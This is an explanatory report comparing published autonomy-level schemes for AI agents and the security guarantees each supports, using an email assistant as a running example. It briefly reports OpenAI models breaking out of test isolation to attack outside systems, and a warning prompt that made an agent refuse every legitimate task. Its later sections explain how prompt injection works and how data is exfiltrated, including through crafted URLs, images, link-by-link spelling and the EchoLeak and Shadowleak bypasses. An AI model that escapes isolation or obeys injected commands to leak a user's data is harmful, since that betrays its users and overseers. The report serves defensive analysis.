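# Levels of AI agent autonomy and the security guarantees that hold at each

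## What is an autonomy level, and what counts as a security guarantee?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools, and uses the result to choose the next one. Agents now write and run code, operate web browsers and handle people's email. Some need a person's approval before every step, while others run for hours with nobody watching. Many published schemes use this difference to sort agents into autonomy levels, from tools that only advise to agents that run unattended. The schemes recommend more protection at higher levels.

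That advice is hard to apply without knowing what protection means for such a system. Placing an agent at level 4 ranks its autonomy, but someone who knows the level may still not know whether an outsider can make the agent leak the user's mail. Saying that an outsider cannot do this is a claim about security.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

A large language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) observe in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent only when other software supplies memory and tools. This software, the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model answers with a requested action, and the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four necessary parts: this loop, an interface to tools, a way to decide what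 text enters and leaves the model's context, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks.

Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail and calendar, draft replies and send them, and the user asks it to answer whatever is urgent from this morning. The harness, which is the code around the model, puts that request into the prompt with standing instructions and a list of tools (search mail, open a message, look at the calendar, save a draft, send). The model outputs a request to search, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model then requests one message in full, then Thursday's calendar, then writes a reply and requests that the harness send it. The model has no direct access to the mail server and only emits text that the harness may or may not act on, so much of an agent's security depends on the harness.

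Gertler and colleagues divide the harness's restrictions into a sandbox and a permission model. The sandbox determines which files, networks and processes the agent's code can reach. The permission model sets which actions run automatically, which wait for the user and which never run. Either can fail while the other works; for example, a program that stays inside its sandbox can still delete everything in its own folder. A written instruction to the AI model, such as "never forward confidential mail", is part of neither, because the model may follow it but nothing enforces it.

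The choice of harness can change how a model behaves as well as what it can reach. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI, whose models broke out of isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised outside systems. OpenAI later developed an evaluation in which the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when the research set-up was replaced with a production harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The figure is preliminary and applies only to that evaluation.

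Prompt injection exploits the step at which the harness pastes outside material into the prompt. An attacker plants text in something the agent will read, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) describes an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages to some address. The user asks for a summary of the inbox and, if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had asked. The attacker doesn't have to target anyone in particular, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Criminals are already trying this. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at AI assistants as well as at their human readers.

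Prompt injection works because language models don't separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers dealt with that attack through parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database can never run what a visitor typed. A language model instead predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the user's request and a stranger's email. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan for attacks or train the model to favour genuine instructions, and these measures make an attack less likely to succeed.

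David C doubts that they will ever close the vulnerability. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer privileges can get it to use its own. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. This rule would severely limit the mail assistant, because anyone can send it an email and no user would let just anyone send mail from their account.

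### Capability, permissions and autonomy

A developer can change an agent's capability, permissions and autonomy separately, though discussions of risky agents often confuse them. Capability is what the model can do, which benchmarks are meant to measure. Permissions are what the agent is technically able to read, change or send, regardless of who supervises it. Autonomy is how far the agent operates without a person's involvement.

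Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, whose own scheme ranks agents by the role left to the user, give a pair of cases that pull these apart. One agent can call a calculator and nothing else, but it runs continuously in the background and gets through large volumes of sums unsupervised. Another has many tools and stops to ask the user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy and far less reach. (Feng and colleagues call the reach "agency", a broader idea that includes the capacity to form an intention. Permissions are easier to check.)

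If an attacker took control of both agents, the calculator agent could return wrong sums, which could be harmful if an invoice depended on them, but it could not read a file or send a message. The closely supervised agent could do anything its tools allow if its supervisor didn't notice. A scheme based only on autonomy would still rank the calculator agent higher and recommend more protection for it.

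The mail assistant can vary in the same ways. Its developer might swap in a stronger model, remove the send tool, or remove the button that asks the user to confirm each message. Only removing the button changes its autonomy. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision. They hold one research assistant's model, tools, computer and task fixed and describe how it would work at each of their five levels. A level assigned this way does not specify the agent's permissions. Gertler and colleagues treat approval as part of the permission model, but this report counts only the assistant's ability to send as a permission and treats a person's review of each message as a matter of autonomy.

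### Guarantees and measured rates

A security guarantee states that a named property holds against a named adversary, because of a named enforcer, under stated assumptions. For the mail assistant, one might read:

> As long as the assistant cannot edit the list of approved addresses, someone who can only send the user email cannot make the assistant send mail to any other address, because the mail server rejects it.

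Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use nearly the same example of what current techniques can enforce. The guarantee is real but narrow. It assumes the adversary can only send email, so it doesn't cover someone who has the mail server's administrator password. It restricts only recipients, so the assistant may still send the wrong attachment to a colleague on the list, and an attacker who has taken over that colleague's account would then have the attachment. It also doesn't cover other ways of sending data out. For example, an assistant that can open web pages might leak data through the addresses it requests.

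Some research papers are just as explicit. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) is about agents that probe other systems for weaknesses. Its adversary controls the system under test, can serve the agent any content, and adapts as it goes. Its disclosure property covers only "declared findings". In *PACE* (2026), the attacker may write both the untrusted text and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the defender can act only where tool calls go out and results come back.

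*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) treats the model as a component that an attacker may already control, so protections have to be enforced outside the model. The paper compares this to an operating system, which should stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email. It assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the host machine and that the initial pairing between the system and its peers is secure, since a successful impersonation during pairing would defeat every protection that relies on it.

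A measured rate is how often attacks succeeded in a particular test, such as none of 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email. That result comes from an agent similar to the mail assistant. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, gave an agent an email address and a file of secrets, then posted the address on a programmers' forum and invited people to extract the contents. Three days later he had 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders and no leak. By June the count had reached 6,000, still with no leak, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The defence was a short written prompt to a strong model, Claude Opus 4.6.

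It is hard to know what this impressive record predicts. Even if the attempts had been independent draws from the attacks the agent will meet in future, zero successes in 6,000 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about one in 2,000. But they were not such draws. Irarrázaval says that most were one-shot attempts and that a patient attacker with twenty back-and-forth emails would be more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks the agent also began skipping messages as probable injections, which made it harder to inject, and he had to restart it several times. Willison concluded that the test "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker, and he still would not deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

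Attack success rates also depend on the attacker. Anthropic reports that, on a fixed collection of known attacks, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 0.1% when the attacker had one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. For tool use, the category closest to the mail assistant, the fifteen-attempt rate was 0.0%. Anthropic also ran coding tests on the same model with an automated attacker that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models and had 200 attempts at each scenario. In these tests, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Extra filters for injected text reduced these figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely have such advantages.

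Defences can prevent every attack in a test for different reasons. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) reports a small experiment in which no attacks succeeded against either of two defences: a warning in the system prompt, and a gate that refuses any high-risk action unless the platform has recorded a confirmation, which an email cannot forge. Against attackers who knew the system prompt, the model behind the gate proposed the malicious action in 57% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. With only the warning, the model proposed the action in a third of cases, and those attacks failed only because the model did not follow through. The warning also stopped the agent from completing any of the twenty legitimate tasks.

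Yin tried for seven rounds to break the warning and failed, so it remains a prediction that a stronger attack would succeed. An engineer can at least inspect why the gate's attack success rate was zero and see its weak point. Yin cites a similar gate whose attack success rate was zero when its records were intact but 8.8% when a tenth of the confirmations were forged, so the guarantee depended on the records being honest.

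### Five properties

A guarantee could be about almost any property, so a short fixed list helps. The five properties below cover most of what the mail assistant's owner would worry about. They overlap with two lists from 2026, one by Qu and colleagues and the other in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies by Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues.

| Property | What it requires | How the mail assistant could violate it | Nearest entry in Baek and colleagues | Nearest entry in Qu and colleagues |
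|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Private data reaches only those entitled to it | It quotes a salary letter in a reply to a stranger | Confidentiality | Data flow integrity |
| Instruction integrity | Only authorised parties steer the agent | It obeys a command hidden in a newsletter | Goal integrity; interaction and trust integrity | Instruction integrity |
| Authorisation | Every action is within delegated authority | The user asks for a draft and it sends the message | Action and authorisation integrity | Instruction integrity, in part |
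| State integrity | Nobody corrupts the agent's memory | It stores a false bank account number from an email and uses it weeks later | State and knowledge integrity | No separate entry |
| Recoverability | Somebody can undo the harm | It permanently deletes a folder | None | None |

Instruction integrity and authorisation are easy to confuse, but either can fail without the other. If a hidden command makes the assistant decline a meeting, instruction integrity has failed, even though the assistant may be authorised to decline meetings. An assistant that sends a message the user only asked it to draft has exceeded its authorisation without any outsider being involved.

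Baek and colleagues also list availability, physical safety, and oversight and accountability. Physical safety hardly arises for a mail assistant. Oversight fits better in the enforcer's slot, since a person watching the agent might help enforce confidentiality. Availability is a real omission. In Irarrázaval's test, the flood of mail and rapid automated requests led Google to suspend the account, and he needed three days to get it back.

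The list by Qu and colleagues has two further entries. Tool integrity requires every tool to do what it declares and nothing more, and in a guarantee for one agent it usually appears among the assumptions. (They include it because an earlier list, by Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, took trustworthy tools for granted.) Judgment integrity is more awkward. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent must read, δ an addition to that material which does not change the right answer, and J the agent's decision. Judgment integrity requires

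J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

for every such δ. A sender who pads an email with claims of urgency, and so gets it to the top of the summary, has violated this without issuing any instruction. The assistant has to read the mail in order to judge it, so no one can simply wall the mail off. Qu and colleagues call this the least developed of their four properties. It is missing from the five because a guarantee needs an enforcer, and so far judgment integrity has none.

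Neither list contains recoverability. Oversight, as Baek and colleagues define it, includes the authority to terminate unsafe behaviour, but stopping an agent does not bring back what it has already sent. Recoverability is worth counting separately because in *PACE* the attacker succeeds by disclosing a secret or by causing an irreversible effect that nobody requested, and Willison's advice about deployment also depends on whether an action can be undone. The mail assistant's user can delete a bad draft, but once a message has reached another company's server, nobody on the user's side can reliably take it back, even if a person approved it first.

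## What do the published level schemes actually measure?

In a scheme from the advisory firm Gartner (2026), a level 3 agent waits for a person to approve every action. In NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, a level 3 agent decides which tools to use and when to stop. A mail assistant that asks before sending is level 3 in both schemes, but for unrelated reasons. Graduated scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation to the SAE levels for self-driving cars.

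Three versions of the mail assistant help show what each scheme measures. The first runs when the user asks, reads mail and calendar freely, and sends each message only after the user presses a button. The second is identical except that the developer has removed the button. The third has no tool for drafting or sending. It starts by itself every morning, reads the new mail and shows the user a digest.

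### Schemes based on the person's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the two collaborate, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user about preferences and direction. At level 4 the user is an approver, who supplies missing passwords or signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read logs and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

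Of all the schemes, this one comes closest to measuring autonomy alone, because the agent's tools can stay the same at every level. Determining an agent's level is harder. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. A standby user then gradually increases their involvement until the agent reaches a target success rate, and the amount of involvement needed determines the level. But the success rate depends on competence, so an assistant that gets half its replies wrong when left alone would be rated below level 5, even if its owner does leave it alone all day.

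*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar but shorter scale. At level 0 the system only makes recommendations, at level 1 it acts as a copilot, at level 2 it works independently with approval at critical points, and at level 3 it works end to end with little or no human involvement. The survey notes that a level 1 and a level 3 system may run on the same model and differ only in whether a person approves the system's actions.

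In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) keep the five user roles and add a separate five-level scale for what the agent can reach. At level 1, the agent only works on text it receives. Level 2 adds safe local tools, level 3 adds read-only access to outside sources, level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo. Saving a draft is a level 4 action, and sending a message is a level 5 action. Safin and Balta stress that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so the confirm button doesn't change an agent's level on this scale.

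### Schemes that combine access with approval

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes and illustrates them with a calendar assistant. In Scope 1, the assistant finds free times and a person books the meeting. In Scope 2, the assistant books the meeting once the person approves. In Scope 3, a person requests the meeting and the assistant books it without asking for approval. In Scope 4, the assistant learns from an automated meeting summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and it books a slot without being asked.

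The first of those steps adds write access to the calendar, the next removes the need for approval, and the last removes the need for a request. AWS defines agency (what the agent may do) and autonomy (how independently it does it) as separate dimensions, and mentions an agent that is high on one and low on the other. But its summary table raises both together from "none" to "full", so it has no row for such an agent.

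Gartner's scheme has four levels: Observe, Advise, Act with Approval and Act Autonomously. Observe and Advise agents both have read-only access and differ mainly in how people use their output. An Observe agent might summarise a document, while an Advise agent might draft an email that a person then sends. Agents gain write access at level 3 and no longer need approval for each action at level 4.

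*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) aims to define autonomy independently of permission to act. Its levels run from observing (A0) and recommending (A1) to acting after approval (A2), acting alone within bounds (A3) and delegating to other agents (A4). But an agent at A1 "cannot itself cause a consequential effect", which limits what it can do regardless of who is watching. Autonomy and permission to act seem hard to separate on one scale, even when that is the intention.

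### Schemes based on ability, authority and data paths

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, rank agents by cognitive ability. Their level 1 agents follow scripts and keep no memory between uses. Level 2 adds limited memory and planning, as in a voice assistant that manages a calendar. Level 3 agents plan, act through tools and adjust to the results. Level 4 agents also reflect on past failures and revise their strategies, and level 5 agents have persistent goals and share human values. The top level is an odd one, since an agent that really shared its user's values would in one respect be safer than those below it. (Su and colleagues do worry that the agent might only appear to share them.)

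This idea of autonomy differs from a designer's choice about when to involve the user. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also describes autonomy as a capacity, in its case to operate without external guidance. If autonomy is a capacity, a better model could increase it even if the agent still had to ask the user to confirm the same actions.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, 2026) uses two scales to avoid this confusion. Capability levels C1 to C5 range from a model that recognises patterns to a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy levels A1 to A5 describe how much independence the organisation authorises, with informal names from "hands on" to "mind off". A system's capability level limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system may operate at A3 at most. "Permission" in the title means authorised independence,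 so an A-level doesn't list which files or tools the agent can use.

NVIDIA ranks agents by how predictably data flows through them. At level 0, one request produces one model call. At level 1, the system makes several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model can choose between branches, but only at decision points fixed by the developer. At level 3, the model freely chooses whether, when and how to call tools, and it can loop.

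Some security teams set a level for each kind of action rather than one for the whole agent. The level depends on when a person checks the action. The person might perform the action, approve it beforehand, handle only the exceptions, or review a log afterwards. The mail assistant could then read messages unattended but still need approval to send them.

### The mail assistant under each scheme

| Scheme | What rises with the level | Asks before sending | Sends without asking | Scheduled read-only digest |
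|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Absence of the user | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Authority to act without approval | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy and reach, separately | Autonomy 4, reach 5 | Autonomy 5, reach 5 | Autonomy 5, reach 3 |
| AWS | Write access, then lack of approval, then self-starting | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Scope 1 by access, Scope 4 by trigger |
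| Gartner | Use of output, then write access, then lack of approval | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Power to act, then lack of approval, then delegation | A2 | A3 | A1 |
| Su and colleagues | Cognitive ability | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues (allowed autonomy) | Independence the organisation accepts | A3 | A4 | A2 |
| NVIDIA | Unpredictability of data paths | 3 | 3 | 3 |
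| Separate level for each action | Lateness of the person's check | Read unattended, send with approval | Read and send unattended | Read unattended |

Some of these placements are arguable. An assistant that sends without asking but still stops for help when it gets stuck would be at level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an A3 agent can act without approval if the action can be reversed or the harm mitigated, so the second version of the assistant is at A4 only because nobody can reliably recall a sent email.

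Removing the button raises the assistant's level in every scheme that takes the person into account. The level stays the same in the schemes from Su and colleagues and from NVIDIA, which is reasonable because the model is no more capable than before and data can travel by the same routes.

The digest's level varies most from scheme to scheme. Feng and colleagues would put it at the top because nobody supervises it, while Gartner would put it at the bottom because it cannot change anything. A company that reserved its strictest controls for the highest level would apply them to the digest under the first scheme but give it little scrutiny under the second. The AWS scheme has no level that fits it.

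The schemes also disagree about whether requiring approval changes an agent's level. In Gartner's scheme, an approval requirement helps determine the level. NVIDIA treats approval as a control that a developer might add at level 2 or 3 without changing the level. Two engineers who agree completely about an agent could therefore give it different numbers if they use different schemes.

### What a level is supposed to tell you

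Most of the schemes recommend controls for each level. AWS groups its controls under six headings, including identity, logging and orchestration. For Scope 2, it suggests multi-factor authentication for approvers and cryptographically signed approvals. Checking those signatures might well support a guarantee that nothing happens without a named person's approval, but it would do so in any scope. In other guidance, AWS says that effective security comes from deterministic controls outside the agent and the scopes help organisations decide how rigorous those controls should be.

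Gartner's recommendations also build up by level, from access limits and usage logs at level 1 to rapid rollback and automatic circuit breakers at level 4. These precautions are sensible, but Gartner does not state which attacks they would stop, so an agent with all of them could still leak a salary letter.

In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, reviewers assign the level at the end of the risk assessment. They establish what the system can do, consider an allowed level, and use the company's existing questionnaire to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they try a lower level. A label of "A3" means that reviewers accepted the risk of that agent in that setting, so inferring from the label that the agent is safe would be circular.

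*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels of Feng and colleagues and asserts that higher ones demand more rigorous governance. Feng and colleagues are more careful, though they do say that the number of possible attack surfaces grows with autonomy. They also give an example that points the other way. If an agent at level 5 can generate revenue alone, and one at level 4 can do so after a simple approval, they consider the risks of the two similar. (They propose certificates that would state an agent's maximum level, but such a certificate would attest to behaviour and not to security.)

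Su and colleagues make the strongest claim, that each level brings new kinds of vulnerability. For example, they associate memory poisoning, unstable plans and tool misuse with level 3, and drifting goals with level 4. The link is plausible, because an agent without memory can't have its memory poisoned. But their ratings of low, medium and high risk compare traditional AI, standalone language models and agents, and don't compare level 3 agents with level 4 agents.

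The survey also expresses the problem mathematically, as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent needs a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while keeping each type of expected cost within a budget:

max over π of E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, R is the reward, Cᵢ is the cost of one type of harm, dᵢ is the limit on that cost, and γ makes later steps count for less. New abilities enlarge this model. Memory adds possible states, and tools add possible actions.

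The formula reasonably describes what a safe agent would have to achieve, but it does not include the autonomy level or show that an agent at any level achieves this. The constraint is also weaker than the guarantees a mail user would want. It limits an expected total, so an assistant that leaked one letter in ten thousand might still satisfy it.

### Testing the NVIDIA scheme

NVIDIA comes closest to deriving a security property from a level, because a fixed data path lets a developer check where untrusted text can go. Suppose the digest is a level 1 system. Ordinary code fetches the morning's mail, a model summarises it, and more code displays the summary. The program has a send function for other purposes, but none of these steps calls it. The developer can then claim:

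> As long as nobody alters the workflow, someone who can only email the user cannot make the digest send mail, because no step in the workflow calls the send function.

This guarantee holds even if the model follows every hidden command it reads, and checking it means reading three steps of code. But it is still easy to overlook a way for data to leak. NVIDIA lists one such route, the rendering of Markdown, a simple formatting language. A hidden command might make the model include an image whose web address contains private text, and the display would send that text to the attacker when it tried to load the image. The developer has to stop the display from loading anything external before claiming that the digest keeps mail confidential.

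If the developer adds a fourth step that emails a reply, the system is still at level 1, because the same steps run in the same order every time. But if the model fills in the recipient's address, an attacker may be able to choose it, since the fixed order doesn't restrict what data passes between steps. At level 1, the developer can determine by inspection whether a stranger's text reaches the send function, and in this case it does.

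At level 2 the developer has more to inspect. The model might label each message as a meeting request, an invoice or something else, and each label triggers a fixed series of steps. An attacker can write an email that gets whichever label helps them most, so the guarantee has to hold on all three branches. Three such choices in a row make 27 paths, which is tedious but possible to check.

At level 3, the developer can no longer keep an email away from the send tool by arranging the steps. Tool results go back into the prompt, so an email the assistant has read can influence any later call to that tool. The developer can see this without tracing any paths, which makes the problem easier than the number of paths suggests. An assistant with five tools could call them in 5¹⁰ different orders over ten steps, or nearly ten million, and NVIDIA describes taint tracing (following untrusted data to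 everything it could influence) as "almost intractable" in general at this level.

Some guarantees still hold at level 3. A level 3 digest agent with no send tool cannot call one, however many loops it runs, because its permissions don't include it. This is consistent with NVIDIA's view that most of the risk lies in the tools and that higher levels "do not inherently represent increasing risk". NVIDIA's levels rank systems by how hard it is to work out where untrusted data can go, which is useful for planning a security review.

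NVIDIA's advice for level 3 includes tracing untrusted data at run time. Once such data has entered a run, the software marks the run and then blocks sensitive tools or requires fresh authorisation. The mail assistant's run would be marked when the assistant opened its first message, and every send after that would need the user's approval, which in practice restores the confirm button.

### The objection to a single scale

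Huang (2025) argues in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, that AWS's single scale mixes two things: whether an agent can write or only read, and how closely people oversee it. His example is a fraud-detection agent that continuously monitors a company's payments and investigates anything suspicious. It needs no approval for its queries, but it cannot block a payment or change an account. The agent is read-only, as in Scope 1, but it starts its own work, as in Scope 4.

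Huang also objects to AWS's name for Scope 1, "No Agency". A read-only agent still decides what to search for and which sources to combine, and someone who misused it could gather a great deal of private data. He proposes a grid of nine cells, with read-only, write-only and read/write access on one axis and low, medium and high independence on the other. (He labels the second axis "agency", the word AWS uses for the first.)

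Such agents are not rare, at least in one field. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems that use language models to help keep online services running. It classified them by the behaviour their developers had evaluated rather than the autonomy they intended. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and only two had authority to change anything. An investigator that chooses what evidence to examine next fits poorly in Scope 1, where AWS expects fixed steps and no dynamic planning.

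The objection seems right on a careful reading of the two definitions, but a grid does not settle how risky an agent is. Huang numbers the rows and columns from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two numbers to get a risk score. The fraud-detection agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, and a write-only agent that needs approval for every change scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang writes that the fraud agent is "inherently lower risk" than the write-only one. His judgment may be sound, but his formula ranks the two agents in the opposite order. The numbers give an order along each axis but don't show how a step on one compares with a step on the other. Safin and Balta draw curves that join equally acceptable combinations of autonomy and reach, but they state that they assume no formal relationship.

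### The case for a single scale

Many organisations don't currently choose between a good scale and a better one. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, who proposes six levels of his own, estimates from surveys and conversations that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification and decide on autonomy ad hoc. Gartner finds that companies treat agents as either locked down or fully trusted. In its account, simple agents then get so many restrictions that staff build their own, while more autonomous agents get too few. Four levels are a clear improvement on two. (Gartner also predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance failures, but its announcement gives no basis for the figure.)

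A short scale is also easy to explain. Zheng and colleagues note that their reviews include lawyers and risk managers as well as engineers, and that people may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. Someone who has never heard of taint tracing can understand that an agent will act without asking. AWS's sequence also matches a natural way to introduce an agent, which is to start with read-only access, then allow changes with approval, then drop the approval requirement. A single number leaves out little about an agent introduced this way.

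Zheng and colleagues describe two deployments that show how a scale can make people choose a level deliberately. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They judged it capable of A4 but deployed it at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could have operated at A3, but the company restricted it to advice, at A2, because a wrong decision about equipment may be impossible to undo once it is down a well. In both cases the reviewers had to explain why they chose a lower level than the technology allowed.

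## Is an agent that can only read safe?

Gartner's two lowest levels and AWS's Scope 1 are for agents with read-only access, and Gartner and AWS both call for the least protection there. The morning digest is a read-only agent. No hidden command can make it send an email, but it may still be able to leak the user's mail another way, depending on what its developer meant by "read-only". Developers use the term for at least three different restrictions.

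### Three meanings of read-only

In one sense of the term, a read-only agent makes no lasting changes to files or records. A developer can enforce this with a read-only view of the disk or a database account that can only run queries. A mail assistant restricted this way could not delete a message or save a note for next week. But this restricts only storage, so the assistant might still have a network connection, and even a send tool if the developer doesn't count sending as changing a record.

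In another sense, an assistant is read-only if its harness offers no tool that changes an outside system. It cannot send mail, accept a meeting or delete anything on the mail server. It may still keep its own memory, which isn't an outside system, and it may search the web and open pages, because those tools only fetch information.

In the strictest sense, an agent that can only read sends nothing out. The harness brings the mail in, the model works on it, and the result appears only on the user's screen. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the developer has to restrict the screen as well as the agent.

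| Property | No lasting changes | No tools that change outside systems | No way to send anything out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Open | Open, through fetched pages and displayed images | Secured against outsiders |
| Instruction integrity | Open | Open | Open |
| Authorisation | Secured for stored records only | Secured for outside changes; reads stay open | Open for local changes and reads |
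| State integrity | Secured, if the agent's memory counts as a record | Open | Open |
| Recoverability | Stored records need no repair; sent data is gone | Outside records need no repair; leaked data is gone | No leak to undo; local files may need a backup |

Even the "secured" entries depend on assumptions. For instance, when an agent has no way to send anything out, the company that hosts the model still receives the mail in every prompt, so the user has to trust that company.

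Instruction integrity is open in all three columns. Taking tools away doesn't stop the model from following instructions hidden in an email. Those instructions might tell it to leave a bank's fraud warning out of the digest, or to report that a supplier has a new account number, and the user would see a normal-looking summary.

Authorisation applies to reading too. If the user asks for Thursday's agenda, the assistant should not open salary letters, but none of the three restrictions prevents it from doing so.

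### How reading a page can send data

To open a web page, software sends the site the address of the page. Sites commonly log these requests, as OpenAI explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), and an address can have almost any text added to its end. An attacker can therefore hide a command that tells the assistant to find a salary letter, add the salary to the end of an address on the attacker's site and open that address. Whatever page comes back, the attacker can read the salary in the site's log, while the harness has recorded an ordinary page fetch.

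Displaying an image can leak data in the same way, as in NVIDIA's Markdown example. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) also lists links that the user might click. A search box can leak data too. Willison (2026) collects later cases, including an attack in which Notion's agent passed a company's client list to its web search tool as part of an address.

A user is unlikely to notice the leak. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that someone who approves a "web search" tool approves the whole capability and never sees the individual addresses the agent requests. Interfaces also tend to shorten long addresses, and the attacker can have the model encode the data before sending it. *Silent Egress* (2026) detects leaks from network traffic because an evaluator who checked only the agent's written answer could miss them.

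Developers can restrict which addresses an agent opens, but they can easily leave a gap. Anthropic's chat assistant could fetch only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. The model therefore couldn't build an address out of private text, but it could still leak that text through its choice of links. Ayush Paul made a site where every page had a link for each letter of the alphabet, with instructions for the model to spell out the user's name. The harness permitted all of these links, and each one the model opened revealed a letter to the site. A choice among 26 links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and a ten-letter name takes ten page views. According to Willison, Paul extracted the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic stopped the assistant from following links on fetched pages.

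OpenAI has two measures of this kind. Safe Url looks for requests that would pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting released in June 2026, limits outbound requests more broadly. OpenAI warns on its help page that injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer in this mode, which matches the last column of the table. Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined attacker.

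### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security researchers Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's mail and files. Copilot had read access but could not send email by itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker sent the employee a message that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the message and followed the instructions in it. Its answer contained an image whose address included private information. The employee's app requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, which sent that information to the attacker.

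Microsoft had defences against each stage of the attack, but Aim Labs got past all of them. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the app loaded images only from approved domains. The failure of the list of approved domains is the most worrying for anyone writing a security guarantee, because the list was outside the model and the app enforced it correctly. The image request went to an approved Microsoft domain, but a service on that domain fetched other addresses on request and so passed the data on.

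An approved list protects confidentiality only if the attacker cannot receive data through anything on it. In two later cases from Willison's collection, the list did not meet this condition. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which the researchers bought. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, so an attacker could have the agent upload files to the attacker's account there.

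EchoLeak is often called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to click on anything malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, notes that the data was retrieved only because the employee had asked Copilot something. It classes EchoLeak as a demonstrated attack rather than realised harm, since nobody has documented harm to a customer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

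The same paper describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent itself opened the attacker's address from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring the user's computer might have seen nothing. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

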